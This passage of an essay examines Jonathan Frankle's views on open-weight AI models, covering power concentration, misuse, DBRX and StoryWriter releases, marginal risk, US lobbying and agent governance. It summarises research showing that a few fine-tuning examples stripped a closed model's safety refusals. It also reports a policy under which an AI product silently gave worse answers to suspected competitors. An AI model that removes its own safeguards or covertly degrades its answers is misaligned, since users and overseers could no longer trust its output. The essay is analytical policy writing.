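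Naveen Rao, who founded MosaicML with Frankle, made a different argument when Databricks launched DBRX in 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the most powerful models should stay closed for safety. Rao called this "hogwash" in Capital Brief's *OpenAI rival Databricks says Sam Altman's open-source stance is 'hogwash'*. "If you're really serious about safety, you need to decentralise it," he said, and he rejected handing control to one group that is supposedly more altruistic than everyone else. Frankle's link between openness and safety is less direct. He thinks researchers need cheap experiments to learn what makes models safe, a view compatible with keeping some models closed. Venigalla, not Frankle, closed the Latent Space interview by saying that open research would help keep models safe.

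Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, makes the political argument in full in his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He compares AI to railways and electricity, and warns of a "permissioned frontier" where a few private companies decide who may do advanced research. He accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons, but he thinks "good intentions are not a governance system". His main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the answers given to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to the fact that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make".

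Frankle might agree with all of this, but he hasn't made Konwinski's case himself. The MIT EECS profile opens with a warning that AI can never be equitable if only one company builds and controls the models, but those are the profile writer's words. Frankle himself talks there about participation, and he credits the field's success to "good science and good sharing". By 2026 his concern about concentration seems to have eased, or at least shifted from the loss of open models to vendors that lock in their customers.

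### Chips, data and customers

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that people are mostly mistaken to expect open models to spread power. They accept that open weights can make a model easier to inspect and build on. But a company also needs computing power, data, skilled labour and a way to reach customers, and large technology firms dominate all of these. Open releases can even strengthen these firms, because outsiders improve the technology for free and then rent the firms' machines to run it.

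Releasing Frankle's own models, MPT-7B and DBRX, did not make Nvidia or Meta any less important. Both models depended on Nvidia's chips, and when Databricks retired DBRX, it sent customers to a model from Meta.

Frankle has worked longest on making training cheaper, which addresses part of this problem. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a better model for about $73, partly thanks to improvements from a public code repository (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year, putting real experiments within a student's budget.

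It helps much less for anyone trying to compete at the frontier, where Konwinski puts the full cost of a new model in the billions of dollars. Even if the cost of matching a given $1 billion model also fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, which is far from certain, it would take about ten years to reach $100,000, and by then the leading labs would be training newer models.

With many suppliers of open models, a customer can switch, and a researcher who runs a model on her own machine doesn't have to worry that its developer will quietly make the answers worse. But this gives neither of them any influence over who can afford the next big training run. Widder, West and Whittaker are therefore right about market power, but their argument weakens Frankle's case less, because his main claim was that researchers need to see and test each other's work. Researchers can do much of that with small models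 on rented chips.

They can't do all of it that way, because some behaviour may appear only in the largest models. Konwinski proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons, with enough computing power for outside scientists to work near the frontier. He concedes that its budget would never match those of the biggest labs, but hopes that having less money will push its researchers towards ideas the labs overlook. Frankle expressed a similar hope in 2023. He said OpenAI had shown that scale was one path to capable models, and "I hope that's not the only path."

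## How he weighs open release against misuse

Frankle has said little in public about misuse. His clearest remarks are a few sentences in an August 2024 interview with Ross Teixeira for The Markup, a news site that investigates technology. He said he was less concerned than some people that AI could tell someone how to create a novel bioweapon. "Personally, I'm worried about the more mundane ..." he said. His example, which he said "really eats me up", was fine-tuning a model for police biometrics (identifying people by their faces or bodies), which makes it easy to track them.

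Before his doctorate, Frankle studied police face recognition, a form of surveillance that involved no language models or published weights. He was the first staff technologist at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, where he wrote *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016) with Clare Garvie and Alvaro Bedoya. They found that American police face-recognition networks covered more than 117 million adults, many of whom had done nothing more than apply for a driving licence. Of the 52 agencies they found using the technology, only one had a policy that expressly barred officers from tracking people for their political or religious speech.

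Frankle also told Teixeira that putting a technology into the world makes certain things easier, and that the good effects don't have to equal the bad ones, let alone outweigh them. This was fairly frank, given that his employer had published DBRX five months earlier, but he drew no conclusion from it about open release.

### A reconstruction

The argument below is a reconstruction from his scattered remarks. Frankle has never laid it out this way.

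1. Much of the serious harm from AI will come from ordinary uses, such as surveillance.
2. Whether such a use does harm depends mostly on who is using the model, and on whom.
3. Laws and local rules can restrain those users.
4. Published weights bring large benefits, because other people study them and build on them.
5. So governments should restrict harmful uses and mostly leave release alone.

In his remark about good and bad effects, he adds the condition that a developer can't assume a release will turn out well just because it is open.

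The third premise fits the police, because a police force has a budget, lawyers and a city council above it. Frankle told Teixeira's readers to go to council meetings and speak, since they might be the only ones who turned up. He took a similar line that November near the end of *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle* (2024), an episode of Redpoint's podcast Unsupervised Learning. According to TubeGraph's machine-generated summary, he opposed blanket regulation and wanted rules for each application. He thought society could decide not to use AI where it was too unreliable, and gave the example of police face recognition, where the risk to someone's life and liberty was too high.

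But the premise doesn't hold for people who hide what they are doing, such as someone planning a biological attack, who would not seek a city council's permission. If hidden users can do enough damage, rules on use come too late and the release decision matters much more. Frankle's argument therefore depends a good deal on which misuses he worries about, and he gave Teixeira no reasons for being less worried about bioweapons.

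Fine-tuning is awkward for Frankle's case because it is both what he sells and how he expects the harm to happen. The same method can fit one model to an insurer's claims and another to a police force's needs. When Databricks trains a customer-owned model, it at least knows who is paying and can refuse. It may know little else, because keeping a customer's data on the customer's own systems limits what Databricks can see. Once the weights are public, it can't refuse anyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the same problem, that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights. They can take down their own download page, but existing copies remain.

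Frankle's models probably added very little to the particular harm he described. MPT-7B and DBRX handle only text, so neither can match a face, and police forces already buy face recognition from specialised vendors.

### StoryWriter

In May 2023 his team faced objections as it made a release decision about StoryWriter, a version of MPT-7B fine-tuned on books to handle very long texts. The team gave it all of *The Great Gatsby* and asked for an epilogue, and Frankle told Latent Space that several were circulating in the office. The training books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles, many still in copyright, and their use drew a complaint on Twitter. Frankle said Books3 provoked strong feelings, though in this case mostly from one person who wanted a lot of attention.

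The company had released the model under the same permissive Apache 2.0 licence as MPT-7B. After the complaint it changed the licence for "about a couple hours", then changed it back. Hollywood's writers had gone on strike just before the release, partly over AI-generated writing. Frankle said the team had been busy with its work and hadn't thought about the strike. In hindsight, he said, he might have chosen a programming model instead, "because we seem to have no problem putting programmers out of work".

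He was candid about all this and said he had learned a lot, but by his account the team didn't think about who might object until after it had released the model. He left the copyright question to lawyers and said he would keep making models open and let the community decide what it was comfortable using. That doesn't help a novelist whose book is in the training data, because she doesn't decide whether others use StoryWriter. Frankle considered whether the "most right thing" would have been to release no model at all, but he didn't think that would have been best for the community.

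Apache 2.0 grants its rights irrevocably, so anyone who had already downloaded StoryWriter could have kept using it commercially after the licence change. A stricter licence would have bound only people who downloaded the model later.

### What Databricks disclosed about DBRX

Databricks was more careful with DBRX, at least by its own account. Its launch post lists red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, among the stages of development. Staff also collected human feedback to improve safety. But none of the post's five tables of results includes a test of misuse. The closest is a score on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The post gives DBRX's score on grade-school maths to a tenth of a percentage point but doesn't report how often the model refused dangerous requests.

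In its model card for DBRX Instruct, Databricks advised anyone who used or fine-tuned the model to do more safety testing. This was good advice, because Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues had shown in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's refusals. They also deliberately removed the safeguards of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through its paid fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. So keeping weights private doesn't solve the problem if the developer also sells fine-tuning. OpenAI could at least inspect the examples or close the account, whereas Databricks could do neither for a downloaded copy of DBRX. Databricks had also published the base model, from before the instruction tuning, so a hostile user could start there.

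The other protection was legal. Halfacree reported that DBRX's acceptable use policy barred people from using the model as a substitute for professional medical advice, and from publishing its output without saying that a machine wrote it. Databricks could end the licence of anyone who broke the terms, and they then had to delete the model (Databricks, 2024). The licence's closest thing to a product recall was a requirement that users make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version.

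These terms may matter to a bank, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they matter much less to a criminal. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers, including Databricks, and found that they were difficult to enforce and that developers rarely explained how they tried to enforce them. The policies contained 127 different restrictions. Of the 30 developers, 26 prohibited misinformation, but only seven prohibited surveillance, the use that deeply troubled Frankle.

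Databricks asked people for a name and an organisation before they could download DBRX from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Someone then uploaded another copy with the note "Re-upload because original repo is gated". This may have been legal, since the licence let people redistribute the model if they included the terms, but it also let others download DBRX without filling in Databricks' form.

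### Marginal risk, with numbers

People who defend open release often answer that criminals had other tools already. The useful quantity is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools make possible:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it

How much fraud an open release adds depends heavily on what else criminals could have used. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals use a newly released open model in 40 successful frauds a year. If 30 of those would have succeeded anyway with a closed model or an older tool, the release added only ten.

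| What the criminals could otherwise use | Frauds without the release | Frauds with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models with weak safeguards | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Closed models with strong safeguards | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| A similar open model from another company | 59 | 60 | 1 |

DBRX probably belongs in the bottom row. A criminal who couldn't get it would have lost little, because two other open models, Mixtral and Grok-1, were already out. DBRX scored 73.7% to Grok-1's 73.0% on general knowledge and 70.1% to 63.2% on programming.

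But nearly every developer can make this argument. If ten companies publish similar models, nine can truthfully say that theirs added almost no risk, though the ten together may have added a lot. The comparison is useful for judging one more release by a company like Databricks, but it is a poor way to judge whether the world should have open models at that level. The marginal risk of an open model also rises whenever closed labs improve the safeguards on equally capable models, even though the open model hasn't changed.

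In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues judged open models by their marginal risk. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that the research was too thin to establish how much risk open models added. That partly supports Frankle's lack of alarm in 2024, but thin research can't show that the added risk is small either. They were more concerned about sexual images made without the subject's consent, which people were already using open image models to produce and which are much closer to the mundane harms Frankle discusses than to a bioweapon.

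Critics of open release put more weight on how long harm lasts and on the fact that safeguards can be removed. In the top row of the table, a closed developer that spotted the problem after three months could withdraw its model and limit the damage to two or three extra frauds. With published weights, the extra ten a year continue until defences improve or the criminals find something better. Society might accept that much fraud in exchange for cheaper software and better research, but I think the critics are right that this is a poor way to reason about a harm that would be unacceptable even once. The strength of their case then depends on how capable the models are.

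### Did models get better?

In the same August 2024 interview, Frankle said that over the previous 18 months, roughly the period since GPT-4, "LLMs have gotten faster and cheaper, but they haven't really gotten better." His own team's launch post partly supports him. On MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a year newer, scored 86.8%. But on the programming test, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and Claude 3 Opus scored 84.9%, so his claim was doubtful even then.

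It was soon out of date, because OpenAI unveiled its first reasoning model the following month, and Epoch AI later credited such models with speeding up progress. Frankle's account of his work also changed. In mid-2026 he told Hiner that Databricks' data assistant could now answer sophisticated questions by running queries and combining the results, where earlier AI looked for an answer in the obvious place and repeated it. He said this had started to work only in the past few months and that watching it was "nothing short of extraordinary".

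Frankle had allowed for something like this. He told Teixeira that technology moves in big bursts followed by consolidation, and that even if progress stopped at GPT-4 there would be decades of "unimaginably cool and scary things" to come. He never said he discounted bioweapons because models had stopped improving. But his opinion was about much weaker models and needs checking again.

The companies' own judgements have changed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Frankle had spoken of a *novel* bioweapon, which is a harder task than the one that worried Anthropic. If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, some have probably reached a comparable level since then, without safeguards that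 anyone can enforce. This is an inference, and the lag could be longer in biology than elsewhere.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A lag like that helps safety somewhat if defenders use those months to find and fix weaknesses with the stronger closed models, before attackers can run something similar on their own machines.

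Attackers may not need an especially strong model. They can pair automated tools with a cheap open model or with illicitly resold access to a closed one.

Attacks of that kind would fit Frankle's 2024 view rather well, because the harm is mundane and depends on models getting faster and cheaper, the kind of progress he had acknowledged. That dependence is less comfortable for him, since he has spent his career making AI cheaper. Resold access also matters for marginal risk, because an attacker who can buy it could manage without open weights, although a provider that finds a resold account can close it. It is unclear how many attackers would buy access instead of using open weights, and a good part of the argument depends on that number.

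### The argument in Washington

In July 2026, Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had joined more than 20 technology companies in urging policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on open-weight models. Four days later, SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Nvidia's position is unsurprising because it sells chips to companies that run open models. Anthropic's opposition is more telling because it keeps its best models closed and would presumably gain from a ban. Companies that oppose a blanket ban could still support narrower limits, though.

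Chinese models make a US ban on open weights harder to defend. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, Hedlin writes, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. If the US stopped its companies from publishing weights, attackers could keep using the Chinese ones, as in the bottom row of the table. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection, for those who publish open weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

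The lobbying continued into December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open weights. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports the group's argument that companies across many industries benefit, partly through lower AI costs. Frankle makes roughly the same commercial argument. He prefers rules on each application, so he would also oppose a blanket ban, but he doesn't seem to have joined this debate or said anything more publicly about the misuse of open weights since 2024.

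### Agents with the same permissions

In 2026 Frankle talked about agents, AI systems that take actions on their own, such as searching files or running code. He told Hiner that governing them is "one of the key problems of our time". He thinks many companies are wrong to assume that an agent with an employee's permissions will be as safe as the employee, because an agent can work at a scale no person could and connect facts a person would never have time to connect. It "can do a lot of weird stuff" without any bad intention. He said he had no single fix for the problem.

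A personnel clerk who is allowed to open any employee's file might open five a day, each for a reason. An AI agent with the same permission could read ten thousand in an hour, compare sick leave with insurance claims, and work out who is pregnant. This would break no rule, because whoever wrote the rule assumed that people would read the files at human speed. Police face recognition raises the same problem. Officers have always been allowed to look at a photograph, but searching photographs of 117 million people is a different activity. Frankle didn't draw this parallel, but it may explain why a privacy researcher came to worry about agents.

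A company can control such an agent by narrowing its permissions, recording what it does, limiting how much it can read, and requiring a person to approve certain steps. These controls sit between the model and the company's data, and they work the same way whether the model is open or closed. Databricks offers GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5, among other models, and makes customers responsible for following each model's terms. It also sells tools for controlling agents, so Frankle again has a commercial interest in the problem he describes.

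None of this binds a hostile user. Someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital won't keep records or ask for approval. But the hospital can still limit what an intruder's agent can reach, whichever model the agent runs on.
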